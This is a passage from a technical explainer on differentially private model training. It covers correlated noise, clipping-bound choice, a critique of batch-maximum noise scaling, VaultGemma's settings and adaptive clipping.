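| 0.5 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 4.47 | 3.77 | 3.24 |

Only the number of participations matters when the noise is independent, but their spacing also matters when the noise is correlated, so a curator who relies on a minimum gap must enforce it. Full-batch training has no gap, and Kalinin and colleagues prove that the best λ for their method is then 0, which makes it ordinary DP-SGD.

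They also tested the method on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and ten passes through the data. DP-λCGD was more accurate than DP-SGD at every privacy level they tested, including ε = 0.25. DP-SGD had a slight advantage in the comparison, because its independent sampling reduces privacy loss more than the scheme they used for DP-λCGD.

Many earlier methods with correlated noise had to store past noise draws, each of which takes as much memory as the trainable parameters. DP-λCGD instead regenerates the previous draw from the state of the random number generator, which added less than 2% to the running time for larger models. The λ that gave the most accurate model was usually smaller than the one that minimised the average error in the accumulated gradients, so this error is only a rough guide to model performance.

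### When the record is a client

In federated learning, the curator may want to protect everything that one client holds, so neighbouring datasets differ in one client instead of one example. A client's update is the overall change in its model after all its local steps. Clipping this update to length C limits the client's contribution to the round's sum to C, however many examples the client holds.

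The client clips only the combined result of its local steps, so the individual steps don't need their own sensitivity bounds. Wei and colleagues point out that sensitivity can differ between local iterations, but because of this clipping, the difference doesn't affect client-level noise. The sensitivity of the whole run depends on the bound for each update and on which rounds the client takes part in.

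Clipping the whole update is less efficient when the aim is to protect a single example. Van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) analyse this case in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*. As with clipping only the sum of a batch, replacing one example could reverse the clipped update, a change of 2C. Replacing the client's entire dataset could not change the update by more than this.

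They obtain a μ of about √E/σ when noise is scaled to 2C and training makes E passes through shuffled data. This matches the √k rule if each record participates once per pass. They caution that their guarantees are weaker than existing ones because they assume an unusually powerful adversary, which removes most of the benefit of random sampling.

That benefit is hard to obtain with phones anyway. Pillutla and colleagues explain that a phone may be available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, so a server can't easily pick phones uniformly at random. Limiting how often each phone takes part is more practical. If a phone joins at most 5 of 2,000 rounds, the whole-run sensitivity with independent noise is √5 · C, or about 2.2C. With correlated noise, the system must also enforce a minimum gap between those rounds. Kalinin and colleagues note that their sensitivity formula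 applies directly to this setting, and that Google has used correlated noise at large scale for Gboard, its phone keyboard.

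## What does a fixed clipping bound cost in accuracy?

DP-SGD adds noise of standard deviation σC to a sum that one record can change by at most C, so for a given noise multiplier σ, the clipping bound C does not affect the privacy guarantee. But the noise grows in proportion to C, as van Dijk and Nguyen point out, so doubling C doubles the noise without adding privacy. Too small a C also reduces accuracy, because heavy clipping can change the direction of the model's updates.

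### When the bound is too large

Suppose a batch has 1,000 records, the model has a million parameters, σ = 1, and every gradient has length 0.1. The noise has a million entries, each with standard deviation C, so its length is close to √1,000,000 · C, or 1,000C. The sum of the gradients has length 100 if they all point the same way, and is shorter otherwise.

| C | Length of the noise | Greatest possible length of the clipped sum |
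|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10 |

No gradient is longer than 0.1, so lowering the clipping bound C from 1 to 0.1 removes 90% of the noise without changing any gradient. Lowering C further shrinks the gradients and the noise by the same factor, so the noise stays as large relative to the gradients. Changing the learning rate doesn't reduce the relative noise either, because it also scales both equally.

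Longer training doesn't make up for a loose bound either. Suppose these 1,000 records are the whole dataset and take part in every round with the same gradients. Over T rounds, the sums add up to a length of at most 100T, while with σ fixed the independent noise adds up to only 1,000C√T. But the curator has to raise σ in proportion to √T to keep the privacy loss of the whole run constant, so the accumulated noise also grows in proportion to T. With C = 1, it is at least ten times as long as the accumulated gradients for any number of rounds.

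Comparing the length of the noise with the length of the sum makes the noise look worse than it is. In any one direction, including that of the sum, the noise has a standard deviation of C. With C = 1, a sum of length 100 is 100 times the standard deviation of the noise in its direction. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the sum, and some of the perpendicular directions may barely affect the model's predictions.

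*Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) measures noise by its spectral norm, the greatest length a matrix can give an input of length 1. If the million parameters form one layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the noise at C = 1 has a spectral norm of about 2√1,000, or 63. The sum of a thousand identical gradients of length 0.1 would have a spectral norm of 100. Lowering C to 0.1 would reduce the noise's spectral norm to 6.3 without changing that sum.

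By this measure too, noise outgrows the gradients as models get wider. A layer with 4,000 inputs and outputs doubles the noise to 126, but the limit on the clipped sum stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that training can still work when noise dominates, but they prove that in that case, settings tuned on a small model carry over to a large one only if the ratio of noise to gradient is the same in every layer. To match the large model's ratio with the same batch size, a trial model a quarter as wide needs twice the noise multiplier.

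### When the bound is too small

Suppose a model with one parameter is trained on ten records. Nine have a gradient of −1 and one has a gradient of +10, so the sum is +1. Clipping at C = 1 reduces the +10 to +1 and leaves the others unchanged, so the sum becomes −8. The resulting step is eight times as large as it would be without clipping, and in the opposite direction.

The next table includes the noise, again with σ = 1. Its last column gives the chance that the noisy sum has the correct sign.

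| C | Clipped sum | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 0.5 | almost 0 |
| 1 | −8 | 1 | almost 0 |
| 5 | −4 | 5 | 21% |
| 10 | +1 | 10 | 54% |
| 20 | +1 | 20 | 52% |

With ten records, no value of C gives the correct sign much more often than a coin toss would. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the true sum is 1,000. At C = 10 the noise still has a standard deviation of 10, so the sign is practically certain to be correct. At C = 1 the clipped sum is −8,000, so the sign is practically certain to be wrong. A larger batch reduces the relative effect of the noise but not of the bias from clipping, so the best C is larger for large batches. It is smaller when there are many parameters, because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of their number.

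Clipping also changes the value that training settles on. Suppose a model predicts the same number w for everyone, and its loss is half the squared error, so each gradient is w minus the correct answer. If nine answers are 1 and one is −10, the gradients at w = 0 are the ones above. Without clipping, training settles at the mean, −0.1. With C = 5 it settles at 0.44, and with C = 1 at 0.89. As C shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 1, the median. This improves the model if the −10 is a typing error, but if it is a person's real answer, clipping leaves that answer with little influence on the model.

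Private training of larger models has the same problem. Van Dijk and Nguyen describe the model as ending up within a certain distance of the best solution instead of continuing to approach it. That distance depends on the clipping bias, the added noise and the size of the last steps.

### Why one bound rarely suits every round

Suppose the gradients in a batch have lengths between 1 and 10 early in training, and between 0.1 and 1 later. The curator needs a clipping bound of C = 10 to avoid clipping any gradients at first, but only C = 1 later. Keeping C at 10 throughout makes the later noise ten times larger than necessary. Keeping it at 1 gives every early gradient a length of 1, so a record the model fits very badly counts no more than one it fits fairly well. If gradients grow during training, as they did for the film reviews in Wei and Xiao's experiment, a bound that fits the early gradients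 is too small for the later ones.

Individual gradients can stay long while their average approaches zero, so van Dijk and Nguyen advise keeping C somewhat above the typical length of individual gradients at the end of training. The curator can estimate this length from a related task or from public data. This keeps clipping bias small, but as the average gradient shrinks, noise of a fixed size becomes larger in comparison and limits the final accuracy. Van Dijk and Nguyen suggest adaptive clipping, which changes C between rounds.

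Researchers often take the clipping bound C from earlier work. Hussain and Fang (2025), in *Optimizer Dynamics at the Edge of Stability with Differential Privacy*, used C = 3 because it was standard, and they lacked the computing power to try other values. They trained a small network on 5,000 images with ε between 16 and 64, and left out smaller values of ε because training became too slow. Because they tested only one value of C, we can't tell from their results how much of the slowdown came from the privacy level and how much from the bound.

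Another option is to set C so low that clipping shortens nearly every gradient in every round. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) set C = 1 in all their experiments and checked that most gradients were longer than that. They also divided the clipped gradients by C, a normalised form of clipping that lets the curator tune the learning rate separately from C. Wang and colleagues have no clipping bound to tune, because they divide each layer's gradient by its own length and by the square root of the number of layers, so every record's whole gradient has length 1.

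If nearly every gradient is longer than C, a fixed C is not a loose estimate of sensitivity, because nearly every record contributes a gradient of length C, whether the original gradients have length 2 or 200. This clipping introduces bias because long and short gradients count equally. In the ten-record example, any C up to 1 gives the same wrong direction.

### A limit on the noise multiplier

A curator might instead keep C and reduce the noise by lowering σ. This weakens the guarantee, and an observer can do much better than guessing once σ falls below the threshold that Ertan and van Dijk proved. Their result covers one pass through a shuffled dataset that divides exactly into M batches. The observer sees every noisy update and knows the batch size and everyone else's contributions. The proof also assumes that the record in question has a gradient of length C or more, the worst case the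 guarantee has to cover.

Their measure of lost privacy, κ, is the greatest distance between the observer's error rates and those of random guessing. An observer who guesses has a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 1. The best test lowers this total to 1 − √2·κ. The theorem states that at least one of the following must hold:

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M), or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

In the proof, the observer subtracts the known gradients from each round's output, measures what remains in the direction of the suspected record's gradient, and checks whether the largest value exceeds C. With 1,000 batches and σ at the threshold of 0.27, this test gives a false alarm about 10% of the time and misses the record about 45% of the time. If batches are drawn independently, the threshold on σ is the same, but the bound on κ is about 37% lower, because a record may never enter a batch during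 the pass.

The threshold falls very slowly as datasets grow. With batches of 256, Ertan and van Dijk put it at 0.24 for ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million images, and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images. The clipping bound C doesn't appear in the theorem, so changing C doesn't change the threshold.

Staying above the threshold doesn't guarantee good privacy either. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29. At that noise level ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25, far too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Even so, the noise reduced accuracy in most of their experiments. These are some of the results after 25 passes through shuffled data:

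| Task and model | Batch size | σ | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 128 | 0.29 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,024 | 0.36 | 77.9% | 67.0% |
| AG News, 136 million parameters | 128 | 0.27 | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| AG News, 40 million parameters | 1,024 | 0.32 | 87.5% | 87.8% |

ResNet-18 is a standard image classifier, and AG News is a set of news articles sorted into four topics. Larger batches narrowed the gap, even though the threshold required a higher σ for them.

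The experiments probably overstate how much the noise has to reduce accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk tuned the learning rate and other settings without clipping or noise, then kept them for private training and tuned only C with noise present. But McKenna and colleagues found that the best learning rate falls gradually as noise increases. Some of the results also look like failed runs. In separate runs with batches of 256, each with its own settings, the largest AG News model reached 76% accuracy after one pass and after 25 passes, but only 27% after ten, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

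Ertan and van Dijk say that they weren't aiming for the best possible accuracy. They also attribute the limit to the assumption of a worst-case observer rather than to DP-SGD itself, and don't conclude that private training is infeasible. The theorem doesn't rule out using much larger batches, as the largest private training runs do.

### How large private runs choose their settings

VaultGemma is a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. In their report on it, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest such model with openly released weights. The main settings were:

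- 100,000 rounds;
- an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long;
- a noise multiplier of 0.614;
- a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence.

The team didn't publish its clipping bound, C, but readers can check the guarantee without it. The team used the zero-out relation, so the sensitivity is C. The noise multiplier is well above the level that Ertan and van Dijk warn about. If the 13 trillion tokens of training data fill sequences of 1,024 tokens, one pass takes about 24,500 rounds, and their threshold for that many rounds is 0.22.

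The large batch made this amount of noise tolerable. Dividing the noise by the batch size, 517,989, leaves a standard deviation of about 0.0000012C on each entry of the average gradient. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most C, and the noise over a billion parameters has a length of about 0.04C. With a batch of 1,000 and the same σ, the noise would have a length of about 19C.

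Such batches require a lot of computation. Sinha and colleagues used 2,048 processors, each of which processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per update. They also shortened the sequences to save computation and make room for larger batches. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement lists larger batches, more computation and instability, such as sudden jumps in the loss, among the drawbacks of private training.

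The VaultGemma team chose its settings by building on the method of McKenna and colleagues, who trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They described each level by the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise on the average gradient when C = 1. This ratio predicts accuracy better than σ because it accounts for the batch size. It is about 0.0000012 for VaultGemma. McKenna and colleagues found that the best model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller with differential privacy than without it. Beyond some point, more computation barely helps unless the curator also has more data or accepts a larger ε.

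VaultGemma is much less accurate than a recent non-private model of the same size:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma to be about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Clipping and noise don't account for the whole gap with newer non-private models, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training methods of Gemma 2. The team found no memorised text when they prompted VaultGemma with the openings of about a million training samples, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised some.

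More recent work has concentrated on fine-tuning and speed. *JAX-Privacy* describes how Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. *Private Training Large-Scale Models with Efficient DP-SGD* presents FlashDP, a faster way to clip each layer separately. In a test of pre-training Llama-13B, FlashDP ran at 90% of the speed of non-private training. The test measured speed, so it provides little evidence of how accurate a fully trained private model of that size would be. Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, still uses VaultGemma as the evidence that differential privacy works at production scale, and names fine-tuning on companies' own data as the next application.

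### The case for a fixed bound

A fixed bound is valid for every dataset because clipping enforces it, even for records nobody anticipated. The noise level is also the same for every dataset, so it can't leak information the way noise scaled to local sensitivity does.

A constant bound also simplifies the accounting. The curator knows the ratio of sensitivity to noise before training starts, so they can use ordinary composition without a privacy filter. Estimating a better bound from the private data, or trying several values of C on those data and keeping the best, would use up part of the privacy budget. The curator can avoid this by choosing C from public data.

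A fixed bound is also easier to audit. To check the sensitivity of a round, an auditor must confirm that the program clips each record's gradient to C before adding it to the sum, and that the noise is σ times the same C. If C changes during training, the auditor must also check how the program calculates each new value and whether the noise changes with it. Even a fixed bound takes care to implement. *JAX-Privacy* notes that the parts of a private training program must fit together closely, but many training libraries keep them separate, which makes mistakes easier to introduce and harder to find. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, published in October 2026, announces a federated learning system whose privacy guarantees outsiders can verify. They have less to check when fewer values depend on the data.

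## Can the noise be scaled to the largest gradient in the batch?

Wei and Liu scale the noise to the longest clipped gradient in the batch, which can be much shorter than C. In their experiments, this made models more accurate at the same stated ε. But the stated ε is wrong, because the noise level depends on which records are in the batch, and an observer can estimate that level from the noisy update.

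No one seems to have published a critique of the method. The argument against it relies on the definitions and on general results about noise whose size varies with the data.

### The method

After the usual clipping, the curator measures the length S of the longest clipped gradient in the batch and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σS instead of σC. With the default settings, C = 4 and σ = 6, the standard deviation is 24 as long as some gradient reaches length C. If the longest gradient has length 0.5, the standard deviation falls to 3.

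Wei and colleagues apply this rule to federated learning. Each client adds noise in every local iteration and recomputes S each time from its current batch. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same rule. Some versions also lower σ during training.

The federated algorithm also leaves out a factor of √M for a network with M layers, because it clips each layer to C and takes S to be the longest single-layer gradient. For the three-layer network in the image experiments, one record could move the whole gradient sum by up to 1.7 times the stated bound, even with S fixed at C.

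### Accuracy at the stated ε

Wei and Liu compared the method with DP-SGD on six datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, LFW (photographs of faces, sorted by person) and two versions of a set of shopping histories. On MNIST they trained for 10,000 rounds, with batches of 600 from 60,000 images. At σ = 6 and δ = 0.00001, their accounting gave ε = 0.823 for both methods. The table shows some of the accuracies, in per cent.

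| Dataset and noise | C = 1 | C = 4 | C = 8 | C = 32 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fixed bound | 94.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 88.1 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, batch maximum | 95.9 | 97.7 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10, fixed bound | 57.6 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 39.7 | 68.7 |
| CIFAR-10, batch maximum | 58.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 68.7 |
| LFW, fixed bound | 70.4 | 69.2 | 64.7 | 40.6 | 76.6 |
| LFW, batch maximum | 71.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 |

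Batch-maximum noise did better at every clipping bound on all six datasets. Some of the gains at C = 4 were small, such as 0.8 points on CIFAR-10, and could be chance, since the results table gives one figure per setting with no range. The gains at C = 32 are too large to be chance. Once C exceeds the largest gradient in the batch, raising it further doesn't change the batch maximum, so the curator hardly needs to tune C.

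On MNIST, the method also matched DP-SGD's final accuracy in 5,419 rounds instead of 10,000, which lowered the stated ε to 0.604.

The federated results show the same pattern. With 100 of 1,000 clients taking part in each round, accuracy on MNIST rose from 95.6% to 97.9%, compared with 98.0% without privacy. At C = 32, accuracy was 24.8% with a fixed bound and 97.6% with the batch maximum.

### Resistance to reconstruction

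All three papers also tested whether an attacker who steals a gradient can reconstruct the training image used to compute it. In the 2021 tests, on four image datasets, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time without privacy protection and between 13% and 25% of the time against DP-SGD. It never succeeded against the proposed method.

Scaling the noise to the batch maximum can't explain that result, because S is never larger than C, so for the same σ the method never adds more noise than DP-SGD. The version under attack also used a σ that falls during training, and the attack targeted the first round, when σ is highest. Wei and Liu attribute the resistance to the larger noise in early rounds. In their plot of noise levels, σ starts at 15, which would account for the resistance. But in their description of the attack test it starts at 6, and the first round would then have no more noise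 than DP-SGD.

Wei and colleagues tested theft at the server, at a client after local training, and during local training. They again used the version with a falling σ, and it resisted all three attacks on MNIST and LFW. Adding noise only to the finished client update did not protect against an attacker who stole gradients during local training. This is good evidence for adding noise at every local step, but DP-SGD with a fixed bound can do that too.

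In the 2024 tests, σ started at Cσ/S, rounded up, so the first round had at least as much noise as the fixed method. Reconstruction errors were therefore almost the same for both methods. On MNIST, where an error below 0.4 counted as a successful attack, they were 5.03 and 4.95.

None of these attacks tested whether a particular record was used in training, which is the inference that ε limits. An attacker who cannot reconstruct an image may still be able to tell that it was in the batch.

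### The defence

Wei and Liu anticipate the objection that S could leak information. They concede that the sensitivity may help to disclose a value when someone estimates a mean, but argue that a gradient has many entries and knowing its length does not disclose any one of them. They add that composition only requires each round to be private, so each round can use its own sensitivity. They also argue that ε depends on σ and not on S, so changing S does not directly affect the guarantee. The 2023 paper adds a proof (Theorem 5) that each round is private.

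Differential privacy has to hide whether a record was in the batch, and the length of a gradient can reveal that even though it does not reveal the gradient's entries. A gradient of length 1, for example, could point in any direction.

The point about composition is also correct, but composition only adds up the guarantees that individual rounds already have, so it can't supply one for a round that has none.

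The argument about σ depends on what σ multiplies. *How to DP-fy ML* describes the noise in DP-SGD as essentially a percentage of the maximum gradient norm. That maximum is the clipping norm C, which is the same for every dataset, whereas the largest gradient norm in a batch depends on which records are in it.

### One mislabelled image

Suppose a batch late in training holds 600 images. The model fits 599 of them well, and their gradients have length 0.1. The other image is mislabelled and has a gradient of length 1. With C = 4 and σ = 6, DP-SGD adds noise of standard deviation 24 whether or not the mislabelled image is in the batch. Noise scaled to the largest gradient in the batch has a standard deviation of 6 with the image and 0.6 without it.

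Removing the image from the larger batch moves the sum by 1, a sixth of the noise, as intended with σ = 6. Adding it to the smaller batch also moves the sum by 1, but the noise there is only 0.6.

An observer can also tell the two cases apart by the spread of the noise. To measure how much this gives away, let the output be a list of d numbers, one for each parameter. With the image, the output has centre a and noise of standard deviation s. Without it, the centre is b and the standard deviation is t. The density of an output y with the image is

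(2πs²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖y − a‖²/(2s²)),

and the density without it has b and t in place of a and s. The privacy loss is the logarithm of their ratio:

d·ln(t/s) + ‖y − b‖²/(2t²) − ‖y − a‖²/(2s²).

If the image is in the batch, the average of ‖y − a‖² is ds², because each entry contributes s². The average of ‖y − b‖² is ds² + ‖a − b‖². Putting these in gives the average privacy loss, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

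‖a − b‖²/(2t²) + d·[(s²/t² − 1)/2 − ln(s/t)].

When the two noise levels are equal, the bracket is zero and only the first term remains. This is the ordinary Gaussian case, where the number of parameters doesn't matter. When the noise levels differ, the bracket is positive whichever level is larger, and each parameter adds the same amount to the total.

With s = 6 and t = 0.6, the bracket is 47.2. If the image is absent, s and t swap, and the bracket is 1.8. The last column below gives the chance that an observer picks the right batch, starting from even odds and knowing all the other gradients.

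| Parameters | Average loss, image present | Average loss, image absent | Observer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 2 | 96 | 3.6 | 97% |
| 10 | 473 | 18 | 99.9997% |
| 1,000,000 | 47 million | 1.8 million | practically always |

A valid noise multiplier of 6 would keep the average loss to 0.014 and the observer's success to 53%, however many parameters there were. Wei and Liu's remark about many entries is therefore backwards, because a gradient with more entries gives the observer more samples of the noise, which lets them measure its spread more precisely.

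*The Relative Gaussian Mechanism and its Application to Private Gradient Descent* (Hendrikx, Mangold and Bellet, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for the Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to large privacy losses as its order α rises. The formula holds only if αt² + (1 − α)s² is positive. For noise levels of 6 and 0.6, α must be below about 1.01, and at higher orders the divergence is infinite. Privacy accountants based on Rényi divergences normally use orders well above that, so there would be no finite loss for them to add up for this pair of batches.

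### Smaller gaps, and more noise

A tenfold fall in the batch maximum is an extreme case, and on real data the second-longest gradient may be almost as long as the longest. But in a large model, even a small difference in noise level can be detected. If the two noise levels differ by a small fraction h, the average loss from the difference in spread is about d·h². With d = 1,000,000 parameters and a 1% difference, the loss is about 100. An observer who knows the centre can estimate the standard deviation of a million noise draws to within about 0.07%, so a 1% difference is easy to detect. To keep this loss as small as the 0.014 that the shift causes at σ = 6, the noise levels would have to agree to within about 0.01%.

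Raising σ doesn't help, because the leak depends on the ratio of the noise levels, and σ cancels out of that ratio. It also doesn't matter whether the curator adds the noise to each gradient or to their average. The 2023 paper's text and pseudocode differ on this point.

The observer may not need to know the other gradients to estimate the batch maximum, S. With 600 records and a million parameters, the clipped sum has a length of at most 600S, while the noise has a length of about 6,000S. The length of the noisy sum is therefore between about 6,000S and 6,030S, so anyone who measures it can work out S to within about half a per cent.

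Choosing batches at random gives little protection over a whole run. In the MNIST experiment, each image had a 1% chance of joining any given batch. If one image's gradient stays much larger than all the others for 500 rounds, that image has a 99.3% chance of joining at least one batch, and joining one is enough to expose it. The stated ε is meant to cover an observer who sees every round.

The failure affects only the record that sets the maximum. If any other record is removed from the batch, S stays the same and the sum moves by at most S, so the noise protects that record at the level set by σ. If two or more gradients reach C, removing any one record leaves S unchanged. The people at risk are those whose records the model fits worst, such as a patient with a rare condition.

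Scaling the noise to the largest gradient in the batch reduces it only in rounds where no gradient reaches C. In those same rounds, adding a record with a longer gradient than any in the batch would increase the noise.

### When noise may depend on the output

Hendrikx and colleagues study when noise may safely grow with the length of the output, though they don't discuss batch-maximum noise. In one example, a company publishes the average salary for each job. If salaries for the same job must by law be within 10% of each other, the noise can be proportional to the average, because changing one person's salary can't change the noise level much.

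In its simplest form, the condition set by Hendrikx and colleagues requires that changing one record move the output by at most a fraction η of its length. Noise levels for neighbouring datasets then differ by a factor of at most 1 + η. The guarantee still includes a privacy loss that grows with η²d, where d is the number of parameters, and adding more noise does not remove it. For η = 0.001, δ = 10⁻⁸ and ten parameters, they obtain an ε of about 0.86. With a million parameters and the same settings otherwise, their formula gives about 21.

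Noise scaled to the batch maximum does not meet any such condition, because one new record can raise S from 0.1 to C. For linear regression, Hendrikx and colleagues enforce their condition by clipping the data itself and running a propose-test-release check once, before training starts.

Smooth sensitivity doesn't justify scaling the noise to the batch's largest gradient either. Under add-or-remove, the clipped sum has the same local sensitivity, R(θ), for every batch, so smoothing it gives R(θ) again. As long as the curator clips at C and releases the sum, no valid noise scale shrinks when the largest gradient in the batch is small.

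### Theorem 5

Theorem 5 of Wei and colleagues concerns a round with batch size B in which every gradient is shorter than S. It states that the round is ε-private if the noise z has a density proportional to

exp(−β‖z‖), with β = Bε/(2S).

The proof compares the parameters that minimise the loss on each of two neighbouring batches. It bounds the distance between them by 2S/B, so the densities can differ by a factor of at most exp(β · 2S/B), which equals e^ε. The printed version reverses an inequality and omits the exponential in its last line. Both errors are easy to fix, but the proof's assumptions are a more serious problem.

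The bound on the distance requires a strongly convex loss, but the loss of a neural network is not convex. The bound also concerns the parameters that fully minimise the loss, whereas each round of the algorithm releases a noisy gradient.

The stated noise density also differs from the noise the algorithm adds. Wei and colleagues call the density Gaussian, but it falls off like a Laplace distribution because its exponent contains the length of the noise vector rather than the square of that length. The algorithm adds true Gaussian noise, which can't give the theorem's pure ε guarantee.

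Most importantly, the proof uses one S, and so one β, for both batches. If S is the batch maximum, β in the mislabelled-image example is ten times as large without the image as with it. The density at the centre of the noise is proportional to β^d, so the two noise densities differ there by a factor of 10^d, and the theorem's noise would not hide the image. For the proof to hold, S must bound the gradients in both batches and at every setting of the parameters, so it cannot be measured from the current batch.

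Both papers computed their published values of ε with the moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues, not with Theorem 5. The program takes the number of rounds, the sampling rate, σ and δ as inputs. Because S is not an input, the program would return 0.823 for any rule for choosing S, even an invalid one.

### What the accuracy gains are worth

The experiments show that a fixed C of 4 was well above what most rounds needed, and that these models learned better with less noise. They can't show better accuracy for the same privacy, because the two methods have the same stated ε but different actual ε.

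In one comparison, Wei and Liu held the noise at a standard deviation of 24 throughout training and clipped at C = 4 for both DP-SGD and the batch-maximum method, which makes the two the same algorithm. Yet for 96.0% accuracy on MNIST, they report ε = 0.823 for DP-SGD and 0.314 for the batch maximum. The lower figure comes from dividing the noise by a smaller S in the accounting. The noise level is constant here, so it reveals nothing about the data, and the higher figure applies.

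In another comparison, DP-SGD matched the 97.7% accuracy of batch-maximum noise when σ was lowered, but its stated ε rose from 0.823 to 21.2. This increase suggests how much of the accuracy gain from batch-maximum noise came from weaker protection, although a better choice of C would probably have made the increase smaller.

A curator can get part of the gain without this flaw by lowering C. Clipping then shortens any longer gradient to the new bound, so the smaller noise still covers it. Wei and Liu tested one such method, quantile clipping, which sets C from the spread of gradient lengths. On MNIST it reached 97.1%, compared with 96.0% for the fixed bound and 97.7% for batch-maximum noise. On CIFAR-10 it reached 61.4%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6%. The curator still has to choose each new C without leaking information about the gradients.

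## How can the bound change between rounds while the guarantee holds?

A curator can change the bound C between rounds without weakening the guarantee, as long as the new value comes from public information. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that in DP-SGD, C can be any function of the earlier noisy outputs, provided the noise's standard deviation is always σ times the current C. The privacy loss is then the same as with a fixed bound.

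This works because an observer who has seen the earlier outputs already knows C when the round begins. Dividing the round's noisy sum by C leaves a sum with sensitivity 1 and noise of standard deviation σ. Every round has the same ratio of sensitivity to noise, so ordinary composition applies and the curator doesn't need a privacy filter. The batch maximum can't be used as C, because it comes from the current batch, which the observer hasn't seen.

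### Schedules fixed before training

The simplest public rule is a schedule that depends only on the round number t. Wei and Liu, who proposed the batch-maximum rule, also describe three schedules of this kind. In each, C₀ is the starting bound and g sets the speed:

- linear, with C = C₀(1 − gt);
- exponential, with C = C₀e^(−gt);
- cyclic, in which C falls and rises in a triangular pattern and each cycle starts lower than the one before.

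A linear schedule reaches zero after 1/g rounds, so training has to stop before then. *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD* (2021) uses an exponential schedule, in which C falls by a chosen factor ρ over the whole run. With C₀ = 4, ρ = 8 and σ = 6, the clipping bound falls from 4 to 0.5, and the standard deviation of the noise falls from 24 to 3. Unlike batch-maximum noise, this smaller noise still covers every record, because each record's gradient is clipped to the smaller bound.

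The 2021 paper chooses σ with the central-limit approximation. A numerical accountant is safer, and it needs no changes because σ stays constant. *Dyn-D²P* (2025) applies the same decay to decentralised learning, in which participants exchange models with each other instead of with a server. It can also let each step's privacy loss grow during training, which lowers the noise further in later steps, but those losses do count against the privacy budget.

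A poor schedule for the bound reduces accuracy but does not weaken the privacy guarantee. A falling bound would have been a bad choice for the film-review network, because its gradients grew several times over. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019) point out in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* that a whole schedule is even harder to choose than a single value. They cite earlier work in which lowering the bound C partway through training made a language model more accurate.

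### Adaptive clipping

Andrew and colleagues use a noisy count to adjust the bound to the data between rounds. Their method protects whole clients in federated learning, but it also protects individual examples if each client holds only one.

Along with its clipped update, each client sends one bit, which is 1 if the update's length before clipping was at most C and 0 otherwise. The server adds up the bits, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and divides by the expected number of clients. This gives a noisy fraction b, and the bound for the next round is

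C · exp(−0.2 · (b − 0.5)).

C tends to fall when more than half of the updates fit within it and rise when fewer do, so it settles near the median update length. Changing the target fraction from 0.5 to 0.9 would make it settle near the 90th percentile. The rule multiplies C because adding or subtracting a fixed step would be slow when C is far too small, and could push a small C below zero.

Suppose the server expects 100 clients per round, 100 take part, and s = 5. The bound starts at 4, which is too high.

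| Round | C | Updates within C | Noise on the count | b | Next C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 90 | +3 | 0.93 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 3.67 | 88 | −6 | 0.82 | 3.44 |

The count uses private data, so it has a privacy cost. Subtracting ½ from each bit means that one client changes the sum of the bits by only ½. The update and the bit then form one longer list, and their squared ratios of sensitivity to noise add up as usual. For an overall noise multiplier of z, the multiplier on the updates has to be

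(1/z² − 1/(2s)²)^(−1/2).

With z = 1 and s = 5, this is 1.005, so adaptive clipping adds half a per cent more noise at the same C. In the example, the noise on the summed updates has a standard deviation of 4.02 in round 1, 3.69 in round 2 and 3.46 in round 3. The increase is larger for a small group with strong privacy. With z = 5, adaptive clipping adds about 15% more noise to the updates for the same 100 clients, but only about 0.1% more for 1,000 clients with s = 50.

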